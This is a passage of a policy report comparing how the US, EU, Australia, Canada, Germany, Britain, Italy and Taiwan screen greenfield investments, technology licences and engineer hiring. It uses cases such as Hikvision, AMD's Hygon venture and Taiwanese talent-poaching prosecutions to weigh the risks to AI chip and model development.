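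The memorandum itself created no immediate legal obligations, as the law firm Taft points out in *Allies and Adversaries*. Trump wrote that officials would pursue these changes "in consultation with the Congress", probably because CFIUS's jurisdiction comes from a statute. Treasury cannot extend that jurisdiction beyond the statute by rewriting its examples.

U.S. Congress' *PROTECT Act of 2025* (2025), which three senators introduced on 9 April 2025, would require CFIUS to review greenfield and "brownfield" investments (new operations at existing sites) by countries of concern. The Office of Senator Slotkin (2025), one of the sponsors, said it would let the administration stop foreign companies from building or acquiring new operational facilities. According to PolicySoup's *PROTECT Act of 2025*, the bill would apply when an investor buys or leases US property and sets up a business there.

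The sponsors had factories in mind, but a laboratory that leased an office might also qualify for review. A subsidiary whose engineers all worked from home probably would not, because no property deal would trigger the review. This is a serious weakness for AI, since a team can rent computing power and does not need to own a building.

The bill has made little progress. The latest action the advocacy site Modern Action lists is its referral to the Senate Banking Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027. House members have focused on land. A farm bill that the House passed in 2026 would make CFIUS decide whether to review certain farmland purchases by investors from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, according to Reed Smith's *National security meets the Farm Bill*. ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Expansion Bill Targets Foreign Adversary Purchases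 of US Agricultural Land* describes a wider bill on farmland and property near sensitive sites, which the chairman of the House China committee introduced a week after the vote.

Treasury has moved faster on the part of the memorandum that encourages investment. In 2026 it proposed a Known Investor Program, which may simplify filing for certain foreign investors who often come before CFIUS, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Treasury says the changes are meant to attract more investment from allies and partners. Dechert's 2026 guide still describes the greenfield expansion as something for officials to consider. As far as the public record shows, by December 2026 neither Congress nor Treasury had extended CFIUS's power to greenfield investment or turned the promise about talent into an investment rule.

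### The European and Australian rules

The revised EU regulation defines greenfield investment, in essence, as a foreign investor setting up a new business or facility in the EU. It leaves each government to decide whether its own screening law will cover these projects.

Investors will no longer be able to enter the single market unscreened by buying a chip designer, but they can still open a chip laboratory in a country that does not screen new businesses. The laboratory could then recruit from all 27 countries, because EU citizens can work anywhere in the Union. If the laboratory later tried to buy a European chip designer, its parent would face review, because the regulation covers purchases by foreign investors' EU subsidiaries.

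Since January 2021, Australia's Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act has required foreign investors to notify the government before they start a "national security business", however little they invest. The Treasurer can then prohibit the plan or attach conditions.

Australia's definition of a national security business includes those that develop, make or supply critical technology intended for military or intelligence use, operate critical infrastructure, or have access to classified information. A new laboratory that built targeting software for the Australian armed forces would need approval, but one that trained a general-purpose model for commercial customers might not. Investors controlled by foreign governments face a stricter rule and generally need approval to start any Australian business. Australian law therefore covers new companies, but whether a privately owned AI developer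 needs approval depends on the intended use of its technology, much as it does under the current British definition.

### Canada's orders against Hikvision and TikTok

Canadian law is broader because the Investment Canada Act covers the establishment of a "new Canadian business" in any sector. The investor must notify the government before the business starts or within 30 days after, and the industry minister then has 45 days to decide whether it could harm national security. After a further review, the cabinet can impose conditions or order the investor to give up the business. Justice Furlanetto set out this procedure in the Hikvision case (*Public Order and Reasons*, 2025).

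Hikvision Canada began selling security cameras and related equipment in May 2015. Its parent is a Chinese company in which a Chinese government body indirectly held 41.12 percent of the votes. The Canadian company did not notify the government until November 2024, after officials contacted it, and said it had misunderstood its obligations. On 27 June 2025, after a seven-month review, the cabinet ordered it to stop operating immediately and wind up within 120 days. It had to dismiss its staff and could not transfer its products to other businesses operating in Canada.

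Hikvision asked the Federal Court to overturn the order on 7 July. It argued that the order was grossly disproportionate, the review was unfair and officials gave too much weight to its parent's Chinese origin, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Hikvision challenges government’s national security order*. The government let the company resume business while the court considered whether to suspend the order.

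In September 2025, the court refused to suspend the closure order. Furlanetto accepted that the closure would cause irreparable harm and could eliminate up to 66 jobs, but found that the risk to national security outweighed the commercial losses. She also counted Hikvision's nine-year delay in notifying against the company. She did not decide whether the order was lawful, and sent that question to case management without setting a hearing date. Reuters reported that Hikvision said it would challenge the ruling and had given notice of an arbitration claim under a 2014 investment treaty. No final decision in either dispute appears to have been published by December 2026.

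The same act led to a different result for TikTok. On 6 November 2024 the cabinet ordered the wind-up of TikTok Technology Canada, which the Chinese company ByteDance had established to run TikTok's Canadian operations. ByteDance asked the Federal Court to review the decision. In January 2026 the government and TikTok jointly asked the court to set the order aside, and a judge did so on 21 January (meadowlakeNOW, *Federal government asked court to set aside Ottawa’s shutdown order for TikTok*, 2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether the security evidence justified closing the company.

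A new review ended on 9 March 2026, when ministers allowed TikTok to stay in Canada. *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (Government of Canada, 2026) says that TikTok made binding promises to restrict access to Canadians' data and improve protections for children. An independent monitor will check the data controls. The minister also welcomed the jobs that the decision would protect and TikTok's commitment to invest in Canadian culture.

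The original TikTok order would have closed the company's Canadian offices but not banned the app, according to Global News' *Canada’s TikTok operations ban overturned by Federal Court*. Canadian users could have kept sending their data to the same service. Closing the offices would have removed TikTok's local staff and ended its investment in Canada, but done little about the data risk, which came mainly from the app. The 2026 conditions address that risk more directly, if the monitor can detect breaches.

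The Hikvision order does more to address the risk officials identified, which was the spread of its cameras. It stops the Canadian company from adding customers. But third parties can still sell the cameras, and the order does not apply to Hikvision's affiliates outside Canada. The company argued that existing cameras would become less safe without its technical support. Furlanetto replied that the law concerns future harm, so the government could limit further sales even if it left the installed cameras in place.

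Neither case involved an AI laboratory. Closing one would stop it from recruiting more people and end its daily collaboration with the parent, but the parent would keep any files it had already received and could offer the staff jobs abroad. Closure would also break up a team that another employer might have wanted. In 2022, Canada ordered three Chinese investors to sell their stakes in mining companies (Government of Canada, *National security decisions*), and the companies survived. Hikvision did not have the option to sell. Forcing the sale of a new laboratory to an acceptable owner would at least keep its engineers together.

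### Should governments exempt new laboratories?

Supporters of the exemption can point out that the host country usually benefits. A foreign company that opens a laboratory beside the 40-person firm brings jobs and research spending, while the firm keeps its chip designs and model. Some of the laboratory's engineers may later join local companies or start their own, as Ronnie Huang did. Compulsory review would delay many harmless projects, including those of allied companies that the Trump administration wants to attract.

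They can also argue that export controls already deal with the main danger. A Chinese-owned laboratory in California would normally need a licence to send the designs of a powerful AI chip to Shanghai, and the deemed export rule could apply if it shared them with a Chinese engineer in California. These rules apply in the same way whether the owner bought the laboratory or built it.

This argument is fairly strong for chips, if officials can detect violations, but much weaker for models. The Commerce Department is not enforcing its 2025 control on model weights, and most training code has no comparable control. A greenfield laboratory could train a model and send it to its parent without breaking export law.

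The claim that no existing firm is lost also depends on the firm surviving the competition for staff. If the new laboratory hires 30 of the 40 employees, the firm still owns its files but may no longer be able to design its next chip. In Treasury's greenfield example, hiring is an ordinary part of starting a business, and the deemed export rule does not restrict an American engineer's general skills. Taiwan has gone further and prosecuted Chinese companies for running hidden recruitment offices.

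But reviewing a laboratory when it opens may not help much. Futurewei opened in 2001, long before its neighbour's chips became central to AI, so officials would have had little reason to stop it. If Hikvision had notified Canada on time in 2015, the minister would have had only 45 days to act. To be useful, a power to review greenfield investments would need to let officials review a laboratory again when its work changes, or impose lasting conditions on it.

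Lasting conditions would conflict with another part of Trump's memorandum. It says the administration will stop using "open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries and prefer actions that companies can complete within a specific time. A laboratory can install a security system by a deadline, but a promise not to send training code to its parent would have to last as long as the laboratory stayed open.

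## When does a contract transfer control or technology without shares?

A foreign company can sign a contract with a firm instead of buying it or opening a laboratory nearby. Some contracts give the foreign company power over the firm's decisions (contractual control). Others transfer designs, code or know-how but leave the firm's owners in charge (technology contracts). CFIUS can review many deals that confer control by contract, but it normally has no power over technology contracts. Britain and Italy do, and in 2022 each blocked a licence to a Chinese company.

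### Control by contract in US law

The definition of control in the eCFR covers power from contracts and from "informal arrangements to act in concert". In one example, a foreign company that buys 9 percent of a US business has control because it can also veto the dismissal of senior executives. In another, five foreign investors together own half the votes in a company. They control it if they have informally agreed to vote together but not if each votes independently, and the share register is the same in both cases.

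These investors all own some shares, but the lending rules in the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) also let CFIUS review some loans from lenders that own none. An ordinary loan is not reviewable in itself, even if the borrower pledges its assets as security. But if a foreign bank's loan agreement lets it appoint most of the borrower's directors, collect dividends and decide important matters, CFIUS can review the loan as a takeover. If the bank can appoint only one of fifteen directors and lacks control, CFIUS can still review the loan as a non-controlling investment, provided the borrower is a TID business.

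A long lease can also transfer control if the tenant runs the business as though it were the owner. Treasury gives the example of a foreign company's 99-year concession to operate a toll road, which falls outside the rules because the American owner still handles safety and security, checks the operator's performance and can end the agreement over breaches.

The customer with a right to approve the 40-person firm's product plans fits none of these examples, because it has not made a loan with shareholder-like rights or leased the business. The regulation's list of takeovers begins with the word "including", so CFIUS could argue that other arrangements also count. The firm could reply that a demanding customer is not an acquirer. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever made that argument.

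### Variable interest entities

Chinese internet companies have shown how far contracts can replace ownership. China restricts foreign ownership of many internet services, so companies that wanted foreign money adopted a structure called the variable interest entity. The name comes from US accounting rules, which can require a company to report another company's results as its own if it directs that company's main activities and takes most of the gains or losses. Sina used the structure for its New York listing in 2000, and Alibaba and Baidu later did the same. It usually has three layers:

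1. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own the operating company that holds the Chinese licences.
2. Foreign investors buy shares in a holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, which owns a separate subsidiary in China.
3. The subsidiary signs contracts with the operating company and its owners. It collects the profits as service fees, votes the owners' shares by proxy, holds those shares as security and has an option to buy them if Chinese law ever permits it.

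The foreign investors therefore have a claim on the profits but own no part of the company that holds the licences. Their claim depends on the Chinese owners honouring the contracts and on Chinese courts enforcing them. In 2011 Yahoo, then a large shareholder in Alibaba, disclosed that Alipay, Alibaba's payments business, now belonged to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said Chinese payment rules required domestic ownership. The shareholders negotiated compensation, but Alibaba did not get the business back.

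If a foreign company used the same contracts with the 40-person firm, CFIUS would probably have jurisdiction. Its definition of a transaction includes acquiring proxies from shareholders, and together the contracts would let the foreign company run the firm. Contracts that resemble ownership this closely are not much of a gap in US law, provided the committee learns of them. An agreement that grants only one or two vetoes is harder to classify.

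### Germany's rule on atypical control

Germany changed its screening law in 2021 to try to deal with those harder cases. The law had relied on voting thresholds, and the threshold for a company that develops integrated circuits is 20 percent. An investor could buy a smaller stake and negotiate for the influence of a larger one. According to the official explanation in the Bundesanzeiger, Germany's federal gazette, the changes drew on officials' experience of reviewing deals.

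The amendment, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie's *Siebzehnte Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2021), lets the economics ministry review an investor from outside the EU that buys votes and also receives any of the following:

- a promise of extra seats or majorities on the supervisory or management board;
- vetoes over strategic business or staffing decisions;
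- certain rights to information.

An investor's additional rights must give it as much say in controlling the company as a stake at the threshold would. An investor with 8 percent of a German chip designer and a veto over its strategy might qualify. Lawyers call this an "atypical" acquisition of control, a concept Dechert describes as vague.

The German rule has two large limits. It applies only if the investor acquires some voting rights, so it does not cover a customer or licensee with no shares, however much power the contract gives them. The amendment also exempts atypical acquisitions from the duty to notify. Investors therefore do not have to guess whether a set of vetoes is equivalent to 20 percent of the voting rights, but the ministry has to find these acquisitions itself, and companies rarely publish the relevant terms.

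German ministers have considered going further. In January 2026 the defence ministry pointed out that transfers of know-how and intellectual property were largely outside the screening rules. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany to consolidate FDI screening rules* (2026), a planned investment screening act might cover pure licences, mainly to stop investors from using them to get around the law. The law firm Noerr expected the same act to define atypical control and asset purchases more closely. By October, according to *Wirtschaftsministerium plant schärfere Investitionsprüfungen* (2026), the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, was putting forward a draft intended especially to protect German companies from Chinese influence.

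### Arm China and the company seal

Both the American and the German tests depend on who holds rights over a company, on the assumption that the holder can use them. At Arm China, the shareholders could not use their rights for almost two years.

Arm designs the processor architecture in nearly all smartphones. In 2018 the British company, then owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, sold 51 percent of its Chinese subsidiary for $775 million to investors led by the investment firm Hopu. Arm China kept the right to license Arm's designs to Chinese customers, which made it Arm's main route into one of its largest markets.

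In June 2020, Arm China's board voted 7 to 1 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu. Arm and Hopu said an investigation had found undisclosed conflicts of interest. Wu rejected the decision and stayed. He was still the company's registered legal representative and held its official seal, which Chinese companies use to sign contracts and file documents with the authorities. The board needed the seal to register his replacement. Arm China then issued statements in its own name that Wu remained in charge, and several lawsuits followed.

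The stand-off lasted until April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative. Until then, the foreign shareholder and the leading Chinese shareholder could not remove the company's incumbent head, even though they agreed on who should run it and had the votes to decide.

The Arm China case is weak evidence about foreign takeovers, since Wu was an insider and no government was screening a deal. But it is relevant to the conditions that governments attach to deals, because a promise that independent directors will guard a company's chip design files offers little protection if a manager can ignore the board. Arm kept one source of leverage, because Arm China's customers needed Arm's future designs. A developer that had handed over finished model weights would have had much less to withhold.

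### How AMD licensed its processors to a Chinese venture

A company can equip a competitor through a technology contract while keeping full control of itself. The best-known chip case began in 2016, when the American company AMD licensed processor designs to joint ventures with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment Co. (THATIC). Fortune (2016) described THATIC as an investment unit of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

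AMD needed the money from the licence, which was worth $293 million, with royalties on later chip sales. Intel's shares were worth six times as much as AMD's, according to TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019). AMD's shares rose 23 percent after it announced the agreement alongside better results than analysts had expected.

The partners set up two companies in Chengdu. AMD owned 51 percent of Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) and THATIC owned 49 percent. In the other company, Hygon, THATIC had 70 percent and AMD 30 percent. Work passed between them in stages:

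1. AMD licensed its designs to HMC, the venture it controlled. They included technology for x86, the instruction set that most personal computers and servers use.
2. HMC licensed the designs to Hygon.
3. Hygon's engineers adapted them for the Chinese market and passed the finished design back to HMC.
4. HMC had an outside factory make the chips and sold them to Hygon, which packaged them and sold them to customers.

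Intel also holds x86 patents and has a cross-licence with AMD, which probably partly explains the arrangement. Keeping the designs in a company majority-owned by AMD made it easier to argue that they had not left AMD's corporate family. TechNode describes a simpler chain, in which AMD licensed the technology to THATIC, which passed it on to the two ventures.

AMD had done most of the underlying design work before the ventures began, so Hygon's engineers started from a working processor and learned how to modify it and prepare it for manufacture. The ventures' processor, Dhyana, closely resembled AMD's first-generation Zen server chips, and its best-known difference was support for Chinese encryption standards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2019 that AMD had deliberately removed features, such as encryption, that would have placed the design under export controls.

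### What AMD told the US government

CFIUS never reviewed the ventures. Wccftech's *AMD Let China Develop x86 Chips For Supercomputers Through A Complex Deal* explains that the committee lacked jurisdiction because the deal gave no foreign party control over an American business. The *Journal*'s sources believed AMD chose the structure to avoid a review, while AMD said it did so to comply with the rules. The Treasury agreed with AMD at the time.

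AMD denied that it had transferred anything improperly (Pressman, 2019, *AMD Denies Improperly Giving Sensitive Chip Technology to China*). According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, the company said that it had briefed the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies from 2015 onwards, that none had objected, and that Commerce had told it before the transfer that the technology was not restricted. AMD added that the processors were slower than others already on the market and that it had protected its designs against misuse.

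This is a strong legal defence. A company that asks the export control agency about a transfer and is told that no restriction applies has followed the expected procedure. The point about performance is less convincing. It addresses concerns about the speed of the chips China could buy, since faster ones were for sale, but buying a faster chip does not give the customer its design or practice in changing it.

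The current regulation would probably lead to the same result. In one of Treasury's examples, an American maker of armoured personnel carriers licenses a foreign company to manufacture with its technology, and CFIUS cannot review the licence. In another, the American company puts its vehicle business, including the intellectual property, into a foreign-controlled venture abroad, and CFIUS can review the transaction. AMD's deal looks more like the licence, because AMD shared a capability with its partner but kept selling its own server chips from the same generation of designs.

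In early June 2019 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company was not licensing any more designs to the venture. This limited the venture to the first Zen generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019). Later that month the Commerce Department added the ventures to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. It also listed Sugon, a supercomputer maker with close ties to Hygon, and said the Chinese military used Sugon's machines. Sugon had built 10 of China's 20 fastest supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*.

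The listing cut off further American help three years after the licence began, but Hygon kept the designs and experience it had already gained. It went public in Shanghai in 2022 and now sells AI accelerators as well as processors. A team that has taken one complex chip to production is better prepared to develop another, but how much the AMD licence contributed to the accelerators is unclear because it covered a different type of chip.

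### The clause that Congress dropped

The first draft of FIRRMA, from November 2017, would almost certainly have let CFIUS review AMD's deal. Its clause on intellectual property, later dropped, covered deals that combined designs with help in using them. AMD's deal appears to have done this, and the ventures went well beyond an ordinary customer relationship.

Whether the clause applied depended on whether the company worked with critical technology, not on which design it was licensing. A chip company with some export-controlled products could therefore have faced a review over a design that needed no export licence. This is the main practical difference between the clause and the export controls that replaced it. Removing encryption from a processor may free that processor from a licence requirement, but it would not have changed whether AMD counted as a company that worked with critical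 technology.

The bill's supporters, led by Senator John Cornyn, argued that China was using joint ventures to obtain technology it could not get through takeovers. They thought export controls were too narrow, because those rules focus on listed items, while CFIUS can consider the partner, the know-how and the likely long-term result together.

IBM was among the clause's most prominent opponents. It objected partly because American technology companies sign many licences and support agreements with foreign partners, more than a committee that reviewed a few hundred deals a year could have examined. Opponents also pointed out that several governments coordinate their export controls, whereas if only the United States reviewed licences, a Chinese buyer could turn to a European or Japanese supplier.

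These were good reasons to narrow the clause, but Congress did not have to remove it and could have limited reviews to a few technologies or to partners from certain countries. When a joint venture needs an export licence for one of the emerging or foundational technologies that Congress left to the Commerce Department, the department can require the applicant to name the foreign partner's significant owners. This gives officials some of the information that a CFIUS review would have provided, but only after the department has listed the technology.

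A rulemaking notice on GovInfo lists the four types of transaction that the final act added to the committee's powers, and an ordinary licence is not one of them. The closest type is an arrangement designed to evade review, but the committee would have to show that the parties were avoiding a review that would otherwise have applied, and a company that only ever wanted a licence was not doing that.

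### The Manchester and Robox vetoes

Britain's National Security and Investment Act can cover a licence directly because it applies to assets as well as companies. Its definition of an asset includes ideas, information and techniques with economic value, such as designs, source code and algorithms. Someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, to use it more than before, or to direct how others use it. Most technology licences grant at least one of these rights.

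In July 2022 the government used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. These are vision chips, which have a small processor beside each light sensor so they can analyse images on the sensor itself. Slaughter and May's *Two deals by Chinese companies blocked* quotes a university web page that listed possible uses in robotics, cars, toys and surveillance.

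The licence would have let the company develop, test, manufacture and sell products that used the technology. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), the parties had already signed the agreement. Ministers found that the technology had civilian and military uses and could help build capabilities that might threaten national security. They said the risk would arise "on the transfer of the intellectual property", and the order prevented that transfer.

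This was the first deal that the government blocked under the act. The parties had no duty to report it, because compulsory notification applies to stakes in companies, not assets. Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) notes that they notified the government voluntarily. The case therefore shows that the government can block a licence when the parties report it, but not that officials can find one that nobody reports. Company registers record changes in ownership, but there is no public register of confidential technology licences.

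In the same year, Mario Draghi's government in Italy vetoed a technology licence but reportedly allowed the share purchase planned with it. The Chinese robot maker Efort already owned about 40 percent of Robox, an Italian maker of robot control systems and software. Efort planned to raise its stake to 49 percent and license Robox's technology. The government could block the licence under Italy's "golden power" law because the law covers company decisions that change who owns, controls or can use strategic assets, as well as sales of shares.

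The Robox decision allowed Efort to invest in the company and share its profits, but not to take a licence to its designs. A review of shares alone could not have separated investment from access to technology as cleanly. Some risk remained, because a shareholder with almost half of a small company has many opportunities to learn about its work. CFIUS can reach a similar result by clearing a stake on condition that the investor gets no technical information. But if Efort had wanted a licence from an American company and no additional shares, CFIUS would have had no new investment to review.

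Powers this broad burden businesses and universities. Read literally, the British definition covers a business that licenses ordinary accounting software. Ministers limit the burden by keeping notification voluntary, and their policy statement says they expect to call in asset deals rarely. Universities still have to decide which of their many research agreements might worry the government, and a small technology transfer office may not have a national security lawyer. Compulsory notification for every licence in the 17 sectors would produce far more paperwork than the current duty to report share acquisitions.

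### Imagination Technologies and staff training

The help that comes with a licence often matters more than the licence itself, as the case of the British company Imagination Technologies shows. Imagination designs graphics processors and licenses the designs to chip makers. These processors can also run AI models, because graphics and AI both require many simple calculations at once.

Canyon Bridge, an investment firm backed by the Chinese state-owned company China Reform, bought Imagination for £550 million in 2017. President Trump had blocked Canyon Bridge from buying the American chip company Lattice earlier that year. Britain let the Imagination purchase proceed under its older and narrower merger law. In 2020 China Reform tried to appoint several directors to Imagination's board, but the plan stalled after British politicians objected.

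UK-China Transparency, a British research group, alleged in 2024 that Imagination had used contracts to give Chinese chip companies unusually deep access to its designs and to train their engineers to understand and modify them. The group argued that the training went beyond normal customer support and could help China build chips for military AI. Two of Imagination's licensees, Moore Threads and Biren Technology, design AI chips, and the United States put both on its Entity List in October 2023.

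Imagination denied acting to help the Chinese state or military. It said it followed export and trade laws, that its licences and support were normal for its industry, and that it had ended its licences with the two listed companies.

The two accounts agree that Imagination licensed graphics technology to Chinese companies and that licensees of complex designs need some training to use them. They disagree about how much know-how Imagination transferred and for what purpose. An outsider would need the contracts, the training material and the engineers' messages to settle that. Moore Threads and Biren also hired experienced engineers from other companies, including Nvidia and AMD, so their later chips do not by themselves prove that Imagination taught them how to design one. Even if the training was as extensive as the group alleges, that would not show that Imagination intended any military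 use.

British ministers might now be able to review a similar licence, because the National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers deals completed since 12 November 2020, even if ownership does not change. It is less clear whether the act covers training. A course may teach a "technique", which the act treats as an asset, but the licensee must acquire a right or interest in it. A contract for 12 months of instruction from senior engineers probably grants such a right, but informal advice between engineers who already work together might not.

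### A licence from the 40-person firm

Suppose a private Chinese company offers to license the 40-person firm's accelerator designs and model, including the weights and training code. The company would own no shares, and the firm would keep its staff and other customers. The table compares this plan with versions that add other rights, first for an American firm and then for a British one.

| Agreement | Can CFIUS review it? | Can UK ministers review it? |
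|---|---|---|
| Licence only | No | Yes, as an acquisition of assets |
| Licence and a 5 percent stake | Yes, if the stake brings access to technical information, because the chip work makes the firm a TID business | Yes, through the licence; also through the stake if it brings material influence over policy |
| Licence and the right to approve product plans and dismiss the head of research | Arguably; these are powers of control, but the licensee has made no obvious investment | Yes |
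| Licence and a loan that lets the licensee appoint most directors and receive dividends | Yes, if those rights give it control | Yes |
| Licence and the transfer of staff, equipment and customers | Yes, if together they make up a business | Yes |

Under the plain licence, an American firm would need an export licence from the Commerce Department to send the accelerator designs to Shanghai, and would probably not get one. It could normally send the weights and training code without an export licence, unless the licensee was on the Entity List or planned a prohibited use, such as certain military work.

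If the firm is British, ministers could examine the chip designs and the model together. They could block the whole licence, or allow the licensee to use the finished model but not the training code. The firm would have no duty to tell them about the deal, and if it didn't, they might not review the deal until after it had sent the files.

The American result is easy to defend for an ordinary model of this size, because many developers already publish weights that anyone can download, but harder to defend for training code and methods that competitors do not have. Export officials could add such code and methods to a control list, but they would have to describe them precisely enough for exporters to recognise, and training methods change quickly. A British minister can decide on the facts of a single deal without writing a general definition. This flexibility leaves companies less certain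 about which licences the government will block.

A licensee that needs the firm's know-how as well as its files can pay the firm for support, as Hygon's backers paid AMD. The British power would probably cover that contract too. The licensee could also offer the firm's engineers jobs, and in a licence-and-hire deal it licenses the technology and hires the engineers at the same time.

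## What happens when engineers are hired instead of a company being bought?

Investment screening rarely applies when a foreign company hires engineers away from a firm, because the firm's owners have sold nothing. An employer has a right to its engineers' work while they stay, and it can stop them from taking its secrets, but it does not own their skills. The new employer gets no shares, voting rights or board seat in the old firm, so CFIUS has no takeover or investment to review. Britain's power to review acquisitions of assets does not obviously apply either, because engineers who change jobs cannot normally transfer rights to their old employer's property.

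If a foreign company hires 30 of the 40 people at the example firm, the result is much closer to a takeover than to one engineer's change of job, which few people would want a government to review. In law, though, it is still 30 separate job changes. Other laws apply whether or not anyone buys shares. Taiwan has spent years prosecuting the Chinese companies and local managers behind this kind of recruitment, and the United States restricts what engineers may share and, in some cases, whom Americans may help.

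### Three ways to hire a team

The simplest method is to hire engineers to work remotely. A chip design company in Shanghai could employ one of the firm's verification engineers, who check designs for faults before manufacture, and let her work from California. She would know which tests catch expensive mistakes and which approaches had already failed. She would have no right to take files with her, but over a few years she could teach her new colleagues much of what she knew.

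A company's local office can hire a whole team whose members already know each other's strengths and how to divide a large project. The company couldn't easily gain that knowledge by recruiting engineers separately. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer can also legally use the designs, code or model weights the team created. It can therefore continue the team's project, while a company that only hired the staff would have to start again or risk a trade secrets lawsuit.

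| Form | What moves | Records that a government might see |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | Individual experience, and new work sent over the internet | Tax returns and payments from abroad |
| Local office | The experience of a team that can keep working together | Company registration, payroll, social insurance, leases and work visas |
| Licence-and-hire deal | The team, with the right to use its earlier designs, code or weights | Stock market disclosures, merger filings and any export licence application |

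Most of these records go to tax, labour or company authorities, which have no particular reason to look for transfers of chip technology. The records may also name an employer without showing who controls it.

### Taiwan's ban on unapproved business

Article 40-1 of Taiwan's act on relations with China bars Chinese companies from doing business in Taiwan without official approval and a registered branch or office. The ban also covers companies that Chinese firms have invested in elsewhere. An approved Chinese office can quote prices, sign contracts and study the market, but it can't do research and development. The Taiwan High Court's *臺灣高等法院刑事判決 114年度上易字第899號* explains that officials do not allow Chinese companies to set up chip design businesses in Taiwan at all.

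Taiwanese engineers can legally work for Chinese chip companies, except in some sensitive sectors, according to Wccftech's *Taiwan Prosecutors Accuse China’s Bitmain of Illegally Poaching TSMC, MediaTek Engineers*. Prosecutors therefore usually charge the people who run an unapproved office rather than its ordinary staff.

Bitmain, a Beijing company that designs cryptocurrency mining chips, was an early test of the law. In March 2021, investigators searched its two Taiwanese units, WiseCore and IC Link, on suspicion that it had illegally recruited hundreds of engineers over three years (Taipei Times, 2021). A prosecutors' spokeswoman said Bitmain wanted the engineers to speed up its work on AI chips. Prosecutors did not find enough evidence of trade secret theft, and the case ended without a conviction. *MAC to stiffen rules on talent poaching* (Chen, Tsai and Madjar) reports that prosecutors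 deferred prosecution of four suspects, who each paid NT$300,000 (about $10,700).

The government thought the penalties were too low. In 2022 the legislature raised the maximum prison term for unapproved business from one year to three and the maximum fine to NT$15 million, about $480,000. It also made lending one's name to a Chinese company a separate offence and let courts fine companies as well as the people who run them. In the last week of May that year, investigators raided 10 companies with suspected Chinese ties (Winston & Strawn's *Taiwan’s MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (2022)).

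### The 2025 and 2026 investigations

From 18 to 27 March 2025, more than 180 investigators searched 34 sites linked to 11 Chinese companies and questioned 90 people, according to heise online's *China is said to have illegally poached chip engineers for many years*. The best-known suspect was SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Investigators alleged that SMIC had set up a Taiwanese subsidiary, which posed as a Samoan company, and had used it to recruit engineers (Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*). Other companies allegedly posed as Taiwanese.

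A year later Taiwan announced another investigation of 11 Chinese companies. Wen-Yee Lee of Reuters reported that more than 185 agents searched 49 sites and again questioned 90 people. Investigators said the companies had hidden behind foreign-funded shell firms or opened offices without permission. The growing number of searches could mean that illegal recruitment was increasing or that the authorities were looking harder.

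In January 2025, prosecutors announced charges and deferred prosecutions in cases involving three companies, including Canaan Creative, another designer of mining chips. They said that Canaan had used a Taiwanese citizen to set up a local company in 2017, and that the local company's engineers uploaded data directly to Canaan's servers in Beijing through virtual private networks. Canaan allegedly paid $15.42 million in "service fees" to cover salaries, research and other costs (Taipei Times (2025)). A tax inspector who saw those payments might have taken the local company for an ordinary contractor with a foreign customer.

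The chip company Novosense allegedly left even fewer records. In May 2026 prosecutors indicted its East Asia sales director, alleging that the director had rented an office in Taipei and hired four former Texas Instruments employees. Novosense allegedly paid the staff in US dollars through personnel firms in Singapore and Hong Kong and did not enrol them in the usual employee insurance (Focus Taiwan, *China IC firm employee indicted over illegal operations in Taiwan*, 2026). The four worked in sales and customer service, so the case is more about unapproved business than the transfer of design skills.

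New cases continue to appear. On 1 October 2026, Taipei prosecutors indicted a man for allegedly running an unregistered office for a Chinese semiconductor company and asked for an 18-month prison sentence (Focus Taiwan's *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm* (2026)).

### How a team of 30 to 40 engineers changed employers

Convictions provide firmer evidence than announcements of raids. One from August 2025, Hsinchu District Court's *臺灣新竹地方法院刑事判決 113年度易字第776號*, shows how a Chinese group kept a Taiwanese design team after officials had refused to register its new employer. The group included Will Semiconductor of Shanghai and OmniVision, an American chip company that Will had bought. The defendants confessed, and the court adopted the prosecutors' account of events:

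1. The American company Synaptics sold its Asian business in touch and display chips for phones for $120 million. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Will owned 70 percent of the buyer, and a Chinese investment fund owned the rest.
2. In March 2020 OmniVision's finance chief planned to move the Taiwanese engineers to a local branch of Fannsee, an American company linked to the group. Taiwan refused to register the branch.
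3. The owner of a Taiwanese equipment-leasing firm renamed it Wandian. From 16 April it took over the team's office and equipment, along with at least 30 to 40 engineers.
4. Fannsee paid Wandian for design work, and the results went to the business that the group had bought. Managers in Taiwan and Shanghai kept in touch through a group chat.

Wandian's owner had no background in chip design. The engineers kept working in the same office under the same local boss, while the new company name and the contract with Fannsee hid the connection to Shanghai. Investigators did not search the offices until July 2023, more than three years after the move.

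The court fined Wandian NT$500,000, about $16,000. It sentenced the owner to six months in prison, which he could convert into a fine of NT$1,000 a day, or roughly NT$180,000 in total. The engineers' boss received a suspended five-month sentence and had to pay NT$300,000. The court confiscated laptops and documents, but it did not break up the team or recover designs that had already gone to the group. Wandian was still operating at sentencing, which was one reason the court refused to suspend the owner's prison term.

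Taiwan correctly identified the Fannsee branch as a problem, but refusing to register it did not stop the engineers from moving together to another employer, Wandian. Reviewing only new foreign subsidiaries would not have stopped the move either, because Wandian was an existing local firm with a local owner.

### Control through payroll and personnel

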